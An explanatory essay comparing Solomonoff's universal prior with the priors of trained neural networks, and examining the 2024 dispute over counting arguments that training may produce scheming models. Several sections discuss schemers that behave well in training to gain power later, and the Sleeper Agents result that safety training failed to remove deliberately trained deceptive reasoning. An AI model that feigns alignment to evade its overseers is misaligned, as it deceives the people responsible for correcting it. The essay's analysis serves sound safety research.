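# How universal program priors differ from the priors of trained neural networks

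## Program priors, network priors and the argument about learned goals

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and gives each one a prior, which is the weight a learner gives a hypothesis before seeing any data. The prior halves with every extra bit of program length. Solomonoff's prior is called the universal prior because it covers all programs.

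A neural network, by contrast, is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes in small steps until the outputs fit the examples. But a network also has a prior, in a sense. Its weights are random before training, and a network with random weights computes some functions far more often than others. In the small networks that researchers have measured, the frequent functions tend to be simple. A network might therefore be seen as a rough, practical version of Solomonoff's predictor, and one argument about the goals of future AI systems depends on how accurate that comparison is.

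### Programs, K and the prediction guarantee

A program here is a finite string of bits. What a given string does depends on the machine that runs it. Some machines are universal: they can imitate any other machine if the input includes a description of the machine to imitate, much as a laptop can run an interpreter for any programming language. Pick one universal machine U as the reference machine and measure all programs on it. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x:

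K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a string of one thousand 9s with a string of one thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the first string, but a program for the second has to contain the digits themselves, which take about 3,300 bits. Using another reference machine would change these program lengths by at most a constant that does not depend on the string (the invariance theorem).

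For prediction, each hypothesis is a source, a rule that gives the probability of the next symbol given the symbols so far. A source μ is computable if some program computes these probabilities, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest such program. The universal prior gives μ the weight 2^-K(μ). These weights add up to at most 1 because no allowed program is the beginning of another. Solomonoff's predictor is a mixture that averages the forecasts of all these sources, and each source's share grows or shrinks with how well it has predicted so far.

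To score a forecaster, take log loss: a forecaster who gave probability q to the symbol that came next pays log2(1/q) bits, so a coin-flip guess costs one bit and a confident correct forecast costs almost nothing. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, shows that if the data come from a computable source μ, the mixture's expected total loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knows μ by at most K(μ) bits. The proof takes two lines. The probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence is a sum, and one term of that sum is 2^-K(μ) times the probability under μ. The other terms cannot be negative, so the mixture's probability is at least that large:

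mixture(x) ≥ 2^-K(μ) · μ(x)

Taking logarithms turns the factor into an additive term, so the mixture's total excess loss is at most K(μ) bits, however long the sequence. If a 500-bit program describes the source, the excess is at most 500 bits over a million symbols, or a two-thousandth of a bit per symbol, and still at most 500 bits over a billion. Hutter adds that no other prior with a short program of its own improves on this bound by more than a constant.

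No computer can run this predictor. Even K cannot be computed, because finding the shortest program for x means ruling out all shorter ones, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will eventually stop and print x. A computer can only find ever better upper bounds on K. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a more damaging argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a computable predictor eventually forecast every computable sequence correctly. We could then build a sequence whose next bit is always one that the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor's loss on it is at least one bit at every step, so no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence.

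Capping the running time of the programs does not help, because the capped predictor is computable and the same construction defeats it. A neural network is also computable, so its prior cannot be the universal one, though the two may be similar in some respects. The guarantee therefore does not automatically apply to the network.

### Where the halving comes from

Solomonoff's factor of one half per bit follows from counting, though it may look like a preference for simplicity that he added by choice.

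Suppose a machine stops reading once it has a complete program and ignores any bits that follow. If its input is a string of exactly 20 bits, with all 2^20 strings equally likely, then 2^15 of them begin with a given 5-bit program, one for each way of filling the remaining 15 bits. That program's share of the strings is 2^15 / 2^20 = 2^-5, or 1/32. An 8-bit program begins only 2^12 of the strings, so its share is 1/256. In general, a program of k bits begins 2^(L-k) of the 2^L strings of length L, so its share is 2^-k however long the strings are. Coin flips give the same answer, since the chance that the first five flips spell out a particular 5-bit program is 1/32.

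Several programs may produce the same output, and the output's total weight is the sum of their shares. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the shortest program dominates the sum, so the total is roughly 2^-K, where K is the length of that program. They see this as a justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, because indifference between strings leads to a preference for short programs.

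Sterkenburg is not convinced. A biased coin, paired with suitable machines, gives exactly the same family of universal predictors as the fair coin, even though a program's weight then no longer depends on its length alone. The guarantee depends on the inequality above, in which the true source has some positive weight in the mixture, and in his view the appeal to simplicity adds little to that.

### The prior of a network

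The counterpart of the machine U is what Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call the parameter-function map. It is the rule that takes a setting θ of all the network's weights to the input-output function f that the network computes with them. The map sends many settings to the same function. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, define the network prior from it:

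P(f) = probability that the network computes f when θ is random

Here "random" means drawn from the distribution used to initialize the weights before training. For classification tasks, two functions count as the same if they give the same labels on a fixed, finite set of inputs, so the number of functions is finite.

The probabilities can be calculated exactly for the smallest possible network, a single artificial neuron with one input x, which is 0 or 1. The neuron outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise, where w and b are its two weights. It can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input, and invert the input. Suppose w and b are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. The output for x = 0 depends on the sign of b, and the output for x = 1 depends on the sign of w + b. The lines b = 0 and w + b = 0 cross at 45 degrees, dividing the plane of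 possible (w, b) pairs into two sectors of 135 degrees and two of 45. The joint distribution of w and b is the same in every direction, so the probability of each sector is proportional to its angle. The constant functions occupy the larger sectors and have probability 135/360 = 3/8 each, while copying and inverting have probability 1/8 each.

Constant functions are more likely than the others because they take up more of the space of possible values of w and b. Their advantage depends on how w and b are drawn. If b comes from a much narrower distribution than w, the probability of each of the four functions moves towards 1/4.

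Larger networks have something like trailing bits. Many use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. If that sum is negative for every input in the data set, the weights on the neuron's outgoing connections can take any values without changing the function. A function that needs few working neurons therefore leaves more weights free, much as a short program leaves more bits free. This is only an intuition, and it does not show that the share halves with each bit of K.

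In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss the parallel. Lucius proposes that weight settings play the role of programs, that simple functions fill exponentially more of the space of settings, and that training is therefore a version of Solomonoff induction that takes less compute. Dmitry objects that what training learns depends heavily on which solutions it can reach in small steps, regardless of how much of the space they fill. Lucius agrees and calls his slides a simplified toy story, which suggests that even a proponent holds the claim tentatively.

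The prior matters after training because Bayesian learning, the textbook rule for combining a prior with data, preserves the relative probabilities of functions that fit the data equally well. If the learner must fit every training example exactly, it discards the functions that fail and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If f was three times as probable as g under the prior and both fit, f is still three times as probable afterwards. Extending this to real networks requires assuming that training picks roughly evenly among the weight settings that fit the data, an assumption that Valle Pérez and colleagues state openly and label informal.

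### Weights, functions, algorithms and goals

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from sliding between four different things.

Weights are a network's numerical parameters. A function is the complete table of which output goes with which input. An algorithm is a procedure for getting from the input to the output, and very different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, one algorithm for addition modulo 113 (ordinary addition, except that the count starts again from 0 after 112) stores the answers for all 12,769 pairs of numbers. Another treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles.

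The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes a small network that learned this task from a fraction of the pairs. It first memorized its training pairs and did no better than chance on the others. Much later in training, it switched to a procedure based on angles and got nearly all of the others right. Both solutions fit the training data about equally well, but they gave different answers on the unseen pairs, so the network changed the function it computed as well as its algorithm.

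A learned goal is an objective that a trained system pursues, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. It is harder to define than the other three. The adding network has no goal in any interesting sense. A system that plans might contain a representation of its objective and a procedure that searches for ways to achieve it, in which case the goal is one part of the algorithm. But a giant table of stored responses could match the planner's behaviour exactly without containing any such part.

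"Simple" means something different for each of the four, so a simplicity ranking at one level may not hold at the next. The network prior assigns probabilities to functions. K applies to any object one chooses to describe, and the K of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it, even if the network computes it in a different and much longer way. The goal "make as much money as possible" takes six words to state, but the function computed by a system that pursues it competently could be enormous.

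### The argument at issue

Suppose a developer trains a delivery robot to take parcels to the door with a green light, and in every training run that door is also the northernmost one. A robot whose goal is to reach the green light and a robot whose goal is to go north would behave identically in training. The argument about learned goals offers a general answer to the question of which goal the robot learns.

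1. Several different goals would lead to the same behaviour on the training data, so the data cannot separate them.
2. When the data cannot separate two models, the prior decides which is more likely, and training prefers simple models.
3. The preference works as it does for programs: each extra bit in a model's shortest description halves its weight. **This is the step that uses the comparison.**
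4. Capable models with different goals are otherwise much alike, so the model whose goal has the shortest description is the simplest.
5. Training will therefore probably produce the goal with the shortest description, whether or not the developer intended it.

The conclusion is most concerning when the resulting model is a schemer, one that behaves well in training to gain power for other goals later.

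The argument's strength comes almost entirely from step 3. Suppose one goal takes 20 bits to describe and another takes 30. Under the universal prior, the first is 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as the second. If probability were instead inversely proportional to description length, the first would be only 1.5 times as likely, too small a difference to support a forecast. The vague claim that networks are biased toward simplicity is consistent with either ratio.

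Even if step 3 is entirely correct, step 5 is too strong. The shortest goal is the most likely single goal, but many longer goals may also fit the data. If 1,024 different 30-bit goals fit, their combined weight equals that of the one 20-bit goal. Mingard and colleagues make the same point about functions: the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, which can cancel the exponential decrease in each function's weight.

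The word "simple" in step 2 is also a problem, because any prior can be rewritten as a measure of description length by giving each function a code of about log2(1/P) bits. The single neuron above has a "simplicity bias" in this sense, since a constant function gets a code of about 1.4 bits and copying the input gets one of 3 bits. Sterkenburg uses this correspondence to argue against the whole comparison between network priors and Solomonoff's. He accepts that certain networks have a prior resembling the one a popular compression method would give, and finds this interesting, but he doubts that it is useful, or even meaningful, to treat that prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's. In his view, every real learner has some particular bias, and the task is to find out which. Evidence of some simplicity bias is therefore not enough for the argument about learned goals, which needs a bias under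 which goals that people would write down briefly count as simple.

The inference from programs to networks to goals can break in at least ten places:

- Counting goals, counting functions and counting weight settings can give very different odds for the same outcome.
- A change of reference machine can reverse the order of two goals if their lengths are close enough.
- A universal machine may run a short program for as long as it likes, while a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers to compute with.
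- For some networks the strength of the simplicity bias depends on how widely the initial weights are spread.
- Even a proof that idealized Bayesian learning on networks resembles Solomonoff's predictor would leave open what ordinary training does.
- Gradient descent, the usual method of training by small weight changes that lower the error, can fail to find a function that has a very short program.
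- Developers may stop training before the process has settled on the solution that the prior favours.
- The guarantee of at most K bits belongs to a mixture of all hypotheses, whereas training delivers one network.
- The universal prior may be malign, meaning that it gives large weight to hypotheses containing agents who shape predictions to their own ends, and networks may or may not share that defect.
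- A goal may add very few bits to a model that already represents the relevant concepts, and then differences in goal length hardly matter.

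## The 2024 dispute over counting arguments for scheming

A counting argument predicts an outcome from the number of possibilities that lead to it. In the general form given by *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. This is easy to apply to lottery tickets, because every ticket has the same chance. It is harder to apply to trained models, because it is unclear what to count (goals, functions or weight settings) and whether the items have even roughly equal chances.

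In February 2024, an essay criticized the counting argument for schemers. Its long comment thread became a dispute about whether we can learn anything about neural networks from program priors.

### The strict and hazy arguments

The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had set out two counting arguments in his report *Scheming AIs*. The strict one starts from the claim that a model without ulterior motives needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward in training. The delivery robot would have to want something close to delivered parcels. A schemer's goal can vary much more. It could want to fill a warehouse with stamps next year or win a chess title, and either way it would deliver parcels now so that its developers keep it and trust it with more power. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward, so, other things equal, we should expect SGD (gradient descent on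 random batches of data) to select a schemer.

The hazy argument drops the explicit comparison of numbers. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so unless someone can explain why training avoids them, scheming deserves substantial weight as a possibility. Carlsmith finds this version more compelling, although he calls it "not especially principled". He treats the claim that schemers can have simpler goals as a separate argument.

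### A parallel argument about addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond with a parallel argument that leads to a false conclusion. To do well on new data, a network has to compute a fairly specific function, but a network that overfits (fits its training examples but fails on new ones) can do anything on new data. More functions overfit than generalize, so by this argument SGD should select a network that overfits.

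They work out the numbers for a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions from pairs to sums, a number with about 430 million digits. The training set gave the answers for only 992 pairs. Roughly 10^430,096,561 functions fit all 992, and a random one of these would get about one in 20,000 of the other sums right. The trained network still generalized to problems it had not seen.

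Belrose and Pope use an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that the network can compute functions that fit the training data but generalize poorly, and that ordinary SGD avoids them. Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded mistakes on held-out data. The resulting networks fit the training examples almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary SGD found a network close to these in weight space that scored 98.5%.

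Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, which gives outcomes equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Giving each face of a die an equal chance works, but if we gave every orientation in space an equal chance, dice should often come to rest on a corner.

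Carlsmith replied that the number of options of each kind can matter even if the choice among them isn't uniformly random. If a city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others, we should take seriously the possibility that Bob went to a Chinese one, even if we doubt that he picked at random. Carlsmith was not sure which goals SGD favours, but he had no strong reason to think that it favours non-scheming ones. I think the restaurant example works mainly because we already know something about how people choose restaurants, but the two sides disagree about how SGD selects goals.

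The essay puts the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Belrose later commented that "no evidence" in the title means a negligible amount. The essay also rejects the comparison with Solomonoff induction. It suggests that the literature on scheming grew out of Paul Christiano's speculations about malign agents inside Solomonoff induction, and says that neural networks "look nothing like this". One commenter disputed this history, since worries about scheming are much older than Christiano's posts.

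### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher known for counting arguments for scheming, agreed that counting functions is a mistake and said he would never suggest it. He said that one must instead count algorithms or weight settings, many of which compute the same function.

Hubinger gave the example of a learner that sees a few points on a line. Many different programs compute that line, and anyone can make more by taking the shortest and adding comments or other code that does nothing. He therefore rejected the argument that the learner should memorize the points because there is only one way to implement the line but endless ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

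In the addition example, each sum is one of 19,999 possibilities, so a program that stores 992 of them needs about 14,200 bits for the answers alone. Its outputs on the other pairs can be anything, but all such programs together get a weight of at most about 2^-14,200. A program that adds takes far fewer bits in any ordinary programming language, so its weight is vastly larger. Counting programs therefore implies that the learner will generalize, whereas counting functions implies the opposite.

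The same reasoning can still favour schemers. A later commenter compared the specification "The goal is helpfulness" with the shorter "The goal is", where whatever random bits follow become the goal. If every goal leads a capable model to behave well in training, the shorter specification also fits the data, and almost all of its completions are schemers. The commenter conceded that this argument requires a model capable of scheming.

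The dispute also raised the question of whether Hubinger's own arguments count programs. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he compared three kinds of model to Christ, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal. A Christ has the same goals as its designers, a Luther follows an outside authority as Luther followed the Bible, and a Pascal may care about anything in the long term and behaves well for fear of punishment. By Hubinger's count, there is essentially one Christ and a huge number of Pascals. Another commenter objected that he cannot be counting weight settings, because uncountably many of them implement even a single function. Hubinger answered that the talk was a high-level explanation and that he usually thinks of counting infinite strings of bits, or prefers priors that limit total computation.

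In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) still did not see how Hubinger's arguments could have been about network weights, since Hubinger had said that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to count over it effectively. If the arguments were about Solomonoff's prior, Turner thought they were irrelevant to neural networks. A commenter on Turner's essay replied that the people usually associated with counting arguments do not endorse counting functions either.

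### The formal version

Hubinger also offered a short formal argument for schemers. It splits a model into parts, one of which is its objective, and weights models by description length. A simplified version goes like this:

1. Assume that the models under comparison share everything except their objectives. The shared parts take c bits, so each weight contains the factor 2^-c, which cancels when we compare them.
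2. Suppose that only one objective leads to good performance without scheming and that it takes a bits. Its weight is then 2^-a.
3. Suppose that N long-term objectives lead to scheming and that each takes b bits. Their combined weight is N · 2^-b.
4. Let b be larger than a, so that the aligned objective is simpler than any scheming one. Hubinger usually argues for the reverse, but he grants this point here to keep the counting argument apart from the simplicity argument.
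5. Schemers have more total weight if N is greater than 2^(b-a).

With the earlier figures of 20 bits for the aligned objective and 30 for each scheming one, N has to exceed 1,024. Anyone who thinks that nearly any long-term objective would lead to scheming can easily accept that N is that large.

Step 2 favors the conclusion by assuming there is only one non-deceptive objective. Another commenter pointed out that many objectives might be almost perfectly correlated with reward, and that some might be slightly wrong without leading to deception. With M such objectives of a bits each, schemers outweigh them only if N/M exceeds 2^(b-a). Hubinger agreed that his version makes this assumption. He had chosen the simplest formalization to show that a counting argument can be sound and still predict generalization.

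Belrose denied that this "Kolmogorov framework" was the proper formalism for neural networks, but Hubinger did not claim that it was. He used K because it is simple to reason with. He thought it captured some important facts about how networks generalize but was "clearly egregiously wrong in other areas". He objected that the essay's count did not correspond to any consistent formalism, and he was happy for critics to replace K with something better.

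### Fixed structure, size and runtime

Belrose replied that deep learning searches over the parameters of "an arithmetic circuit of fixed structure, size, and runtime", rather than over programs or circuits of varying lengths. The additions, multiplications and similar operations stay the same, and only the numbers change. Solomonoff's prior compares programs by length, speed priors also penalize long running times, and circuit priors penalize large circuits. Two settings of the same network have the same length, running time and circuit size, so she concluded that none of the three priors applies.

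Hubinger said it was "trivially easy" to restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does so. Belrose asked him to show her what Solomonoff's prior would look like if all programs had the same length, or the circuit prior if all circuits had the same size, and that branch of the thread ends with her request.

The 20-bit strings that gave the factor of one half per bit are arguably an example, since they all have the same length. Theorists have tried to settle by proof whether a network's spare weights play the role of the unused bits.

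Belrose and Hubinger came closer to agreement on another candidate, the neural network Gaussian process, which describes the network prior of a very wide network. Belrose offered it as a realistic prior, possibly with corrections for training and finite width. Hubinger said this was exactly the sort of counting argument he liked, but warned that it is hard to draw conclusions about deception from such low-level properties. Belrose told him to make such an argument, because she had not seen one anywhere.

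Part of the disagreement was about words. Belrose held that a calculation that weights networks by the actual distribution of their initial parameters is not a counting argument, because it does not appeal to indifference. She and Hubinger also described the same mathematics of the universal prior differently. He called the prior indifference between bits, since it can be derived from fair coin flips. She rejected that description because requiring programs to halt builds in a strong bias toward short ones.

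### Does a network have one algorithm?

Hubinger's reply works only if we can count algorithms separately from functions. Belrose suspected that this was the real disagreement. She guessed, with 40–50% confidence, that he believed that there are objective facts about which algorithm a network implements, that such an algorithm is more like a Boolean circuit or a Turing machine (an idealized computer) than a neural network, and that we can count these algorithms separately from both the network and its function. She rejected all three claims and said it would be progress if he confirmed that he held them.

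The small network that learned addition modulo 113 gives some support to the first belief, since researchers found a procedure inside it that uses angles. But the task is narrow, so the result provides little evidence about whether a large model has a single algorithm that anyone could write down, or one that contains a goal.

Belrose and Pope make a similar complaint about goals. Some accounts of scheming describe a model as an engine for achieving goals, with a slot that holds whichever goal it has. Belrose and Pope think that goals are mostly a way of describing behaviour, and that training is unlikely to produce such a slot because keeping an engine ready for every possible goal takes a lot of resources. Even an explicit internal objective may not determine what a system does. They imagine a hospital planner that prompts a language model for many plans and picks the one that a classifier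 rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, because the classifier wrongly rates that plan as the safest. It would not start blackmailing the hospital to prevent lawsuits. Belrose later called this part of the essay a fallback that matters only to readers who still accept some form of indifference reasoning.

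### Do the symbols help?

Hubinger compared his formalism to a proof checker, which can detect mistakes in how you reason from your assumptions but not whether the assumptions are true. His main example of such a mistake was the essay's count of functions.

One commenter thought that the notation added nothing. In this commenter's view, splitting a network into parts and assuming that description length is related to the network prior were the same vague intuitions written in mathematical notation, which made them harder to criticize. Belrose went further and said that relying on an obviously incorrect formalism is much worse than relying on none. She also thought that her own side had a formalism, and cited rigorous work on which functions networks favour.

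I find both complaints fair. The algebra exposes the assumption that there is a single non-scheming objective, which is easy to miss in the verbal version. But a, b and N are not measurements of any network, and we can't work out their values from the inequality in step 5.

Hubinger expected to learn more from experiments than from theory. He cited his *Sleeper Agents* work, in which safety training failed to remove deceptive reasoning from larger models. A commenter replied that the researchers had deliberately trained the models to behave deceptively, which leaves open whether such behaviour would arise naturally. Hubinger accepted that they had not observed natural deceptive alignment, but still considered the results strong evidence about whether training would remove it.

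### Questions of fact

Even if everyone agreed on what to count, they would still disagree about how quickly a function's share of the initial weight settings falls as its shortest program gets longer. Hubinger thinks K captures something important here, and that most realistic adjustments leave his conclusion unchanged. Belrose and Pope emphasize a bias toward functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change. They take this as evidence against scheming, because a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when a subtle cue indicates that it could succeed.

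They also disagree about whether a network's fixed size and running time affect which algorithms it can learn easily. Belrose and Pope describe deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to require. Hubinger's formal argument has no term for this limitation. It also omits the path SGD takes, so it holds only if SGD chooses among solutions roughly in proportion to their prior weight.

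The dispute also concerned how far training data narrow down a goal. One reader of the essay cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained a program to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to go right instead of going for the coin. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, although astronomically many stranger rules would also have fit those episodes. The commenter who defended the "The goal is" comparison replied that such a program is nowhere near capable of scheming, and that moving the coin would not help with a model that is, because a schemer would collect the coin wherever it was.

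## What changing the reference machine does to a simplicity ranking

In Hubinger's formal argument, the aligned objective has a complexity of a bits and each scheming objective has a complexity of b bits, and the outcome depends on b − a. Both numbers are defined only once we choose a reference machine. The invariance theorem limits how much a different choice can change them, and Sterkenburg notes that theorists take it to make K somewhat objective. That is mostly fair for predicting a long stream of data, but the theorem helps very little in ranking two goals.

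### The theorem and its constant

Take two universal machines, A and B. Since A is universal, some fixed string of bits makes it behave like B. This string is an interpreter for B, written for A. If the interpreter has c bits, then for every object x

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

To prove this, let p be the shortest program that makes B print x. When A is given the interpreter followed by p, it runs p as B would and prints x. This combined program has c + K_B(x) bits, so the shortest program for x on A cannot be longer than that. Swapping the machines gives the same inequality in the other direction, where the constant is the length of an interpreter for A written for B.

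The same interpreter works for every program, so c does not depend on x. Switching from B to A can lower a hypothesis's weight in the universal prior by at most a factor of 2^c.

Textbook versions of the theorem leave c unspecified. *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* recounts that the computer scientist Gregory Chaitin wanted actual integers instead and proposed proving theorems about particular programming languages. John Tromp designed a language for this purpose in 2004. It uses the lambda calculus, a notation in which everything is a function and a program runs by substituting arguments into functions. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) describes how to write such programs as strings of bits. The code 00 opens a function, 01 applies one expression to another, and a run of ones ending in a zero stands for a variable. The shortest complete program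 is 0010, which copies its input to its output.

Tromp's page *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives a 232-bit interpreter for the language, written in the language itself. It also gives interpreters for BLC8, a byte-based variant, and for Brainfuck, a minimal language with eight one-character commands. Interpreters written for ordinary computers are longer. One entry in the IOCCC, a contest for obscure C programs, is 650 bytes long, and the programmer Justine (2022) reduced the size to 383 bytes of machine code.

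| Interpreter for | Written in | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Binary lambda calculus | Binary lambda calculus | 232 bits |
| BLC8 | Binary lambda calculus | 355 bits |
| Brainfuck | BLC8 | 829 bits |
| Binary lambda calculus | x86-64 machine code | 3,064 bits |
| Binary lambda calculus | C | 5,200 bits |

These programs are tiny by practical standards, but their lengths correspond to enormous factors in a prior, since 2^232 is about 7 × 10^69. They also cover only one direction. The page leaves the reverse of the Brainfuck case, a BLC8 interpreter written in Brainfuck, as an exercise for "die-hard Brainfuck programmers".

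### A ranking that reverses

The delivery robot described earlier could have learned either to reach the green light or to go north. If the green-light goal takes 1,000 bits on machine A and the northward goal takes 1,020, the green-light goal is 2^20, or about a million, times as likely on A. If the interpreters between A and B take 200 bits each way, then by the theorem the green-light goal takes between 800 and 1,200 bits on B, and the northward goal takes between 820 and 1,220.

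The smallest possible gap on B is the smallest northward length minus the largest green-light length, or 820 − 1,200 = −380 bits. The largest possible gap is 1,220 − 800 = 420 bits. So a 20-bit lead for the green light on A could become a 420-bit lead on B, or a 380-bit lead for going north. The order on A is certain to survive only if the gap on A is larger than the combined length of the two interpreters, which is 400 bits here.

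The theorem only permits a reversal, but a machine that produces one is easy to build. Suppose B first reads one bit. If that bit is 1, B runs the rest of its input as A would. If it is 0, B puts a fixed 150-bit routine for finding north before the rest of its input and runs the result as A would. If the shortest northward program on A begins with this routine, the corresponding program for B can omit those 150 bits, so going north takes at most 1 + 870 = 871 bits. If the routine doesn't help find a green light, that goal takes 1,001 bits on B, and going north becomes at least 2^130 times as likely as reaching the light.

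The interpreters for this pair of machines are short. B needs one bit to imitate A. To imitate B, A needs the 150-bit routine and perhaps another 50 bits of code to choose between the two cases. B is also not a contrived machine, since it is just A with a compass routine in its standard library.

Hubinger's inequality is just as sensitive to the choice of machine. If the aligned objective takes 20 bits and each scheming objective takes 30, schemers outweigh the aligned model when there are more than 1,024 scheming objectives. On a machine that makes each scheming objective 40 bits longer and leaves the aligned one unchanged, the threshold rises to 2^50, about a million billion. On a machine that instead makes only the aligned objective 40 bits longer, a single scheming objective is enough.

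### What more data can settle

These changes have little effect on prediction. Switching from A to B raises the limit of K(μ) bits on the mixture's excess loss by at most 200 bits, which is 0.0002 bits per symbol over a million symbols. Sterkenburg gives a version of the guarantee that assumes nothing about the source of the data. On every sequence, the mixture's loss exceeds that of any predictor it contains by at most log2(1/w) bits, where w is the predictor's prior weight. An unfortunate choice of machine makes w smaller, but this raises the limit by a fixed number of bits, however long the sequence is.

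Ranking hypotheses is a different matter. For two hypotheses g and h, Bayesian updating gives

posterior odds of g to h = prior odds × (probability of the data under g / probability of the data under h)

If g gives each observed symbol twice the probability that h does, then 400 symbols make up for a 400-bit handicap. But if g and h always give the observed symbols the same probability, the last factor stays at 1 and the odds don't change, even after a trillion symbols. This is the case for the robot's two candidate goals, so whatever the choice of machine contributed to their odds is still there when training ends.

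A building whose green door faces south would distinguish the two goals. The mixture's guarantee covers the mistakes the mixture might make there, but the guarantee limits only the total loss, so all of that loss could occur on the first day the two goals lead to different doors.

Even for prediction, the invariance theorem gives only a limited guarantee. Sterkenburg explains that for two fixed machines, the two values of K per symbol converge as a sequence grows, but if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, the difference between the values can be anything. For any two of Solomonoff's predictors, there are also sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

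### Machines made to order

This dependence on the machine is called the problem of variance. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. An unknown function takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19. We learn that it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and want to know what it returns for 0.

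Suppose a function returns 4, 8 and 11 for the inputs 4, 8 and 11. Both f1(x) = x and f2(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fit these observations, since the product is zero at each input, but they give different values at x = 0. Most people would call f1 simpler, but f2 would be the shorter program in a language that has a one-symbol command for f2 and no such command for copying a number.

A universal language can have strange commands, so we can make a universal prior favour almost anything. Suppose we give 99.9% of the weight to some computable predictor, however eccentric, and share the remaining 0.1% among all hypotheses as Solomonoff's prior does. Every hypothesis keeps at least a thousandth of its weight under Solomonoff's prior, so the guarantee gets worse by at most log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. But the mixture's early forecasts will be almost identical to those of the eccentric predictor.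 A representation theorem that Sterkenburg discusses implies that some universal machine gives exactly this mixture.

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, one of the best-known defenders of Solomonoff induction, proved a related result in *Bad universal priors and notions of optimality* (2015). As Ebtekar and colleagues summarize it, a universal prior can distribute its probability in any way over the sequences of a given finite length. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), Musat cites Herrmann (2020) and Neth (2023) and calls the dependence on a programming language the theory's main limitation, because one could choose a language to fit any notion of simplicity on finite data.

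Sterkenburg reports a dilemma that Neth raises for defenders of Solomonoff induction, who face two objections: no computer can run the predictor, and its forecasts depend on the machine. They can answer the first by using a computable approximation, and the second by pointing out that predictors built on different machines almost surely converge when the data come from a computable source. But two computable approximations need not converge, so anyone who relies on the first answer has to give up the second.

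Sterkenburg takes the criticism further in a chapter that builds on his 2018 thesis. Some theorists treat Solomonoff's predictor as a gold standard that practical learning methods should approximate, usually by limiting running time and similar quantities. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation in this sense, because we can choose a universal machine that emulates that predictor within the limits and the others only later. A network disposed to learn "go north" and a network disposed to learn "reach the green light" would both qualify, so knowing that a network approximates Solomonoff induction doesn't help us predict which goal it will learn.

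To avoid this conclusion, we would need a reason to treat one universal machine as the right one. The theory doesn't provide one, because every universal machine comes with the same kind of guarantee. An argument that one machine is the most natural would have to come from outside the theory, and Sterkenburg thinks such arguments "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases".

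### Natural machines and information already held

One could reply that nobody proposes to use a machine with an eccentric predictor built in, and that the languages people actually use should agree about most things because they have short interpreters for one another. The interpreter lengths in the table give this reply some support, and actual differences can be much smaller than the interpreters. For example, Tromp's page compares a 167-bit program for the prime numbers with a Haskell expression of 23 bytes, or 184 bits. The 17-bit difference is far smaller than any interpreter in the table.

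If a change of language added 17 bits to every goal, the ranking would stay the same. Adding them to only one goal could change the ranking, because 17 bits amount to odds of about 131,000 to 1. Two machines can also rank goals differently even when the interpreters between them are short. In the compass example, each interpreter was shorter than Tromp's 232 bits, yet the machines ranked the goals in opposite orders. The reply works well for large differences, such as the one between a program that adds and a program that stores 992 sums, but the argument about learned goals often concerns much smaller ones.

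Ebtekar and colleagues give up on absolute simplicity, which they describe as a "catch-all term for any possible preference we have". They instead measure a program's length relative to the information a learner already has, which they call the learner's information vantage point. Formally, they give the reference machine a second input, q, which might be a snapshot of the learner's disks and the web. A program can use anything in q by giving its address.

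One example is the text of *Hamlet*. We could send someone the whole play, a compressed file, or a short command that downloads it, but if they have memorized the play, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. Similarly, if q already contains an interpreter, a program only has to point to it. Adding more material to q doesn't always help, though. A library of every possible 410-page book would be useless, because directions to a particular book would be as complex as its text.

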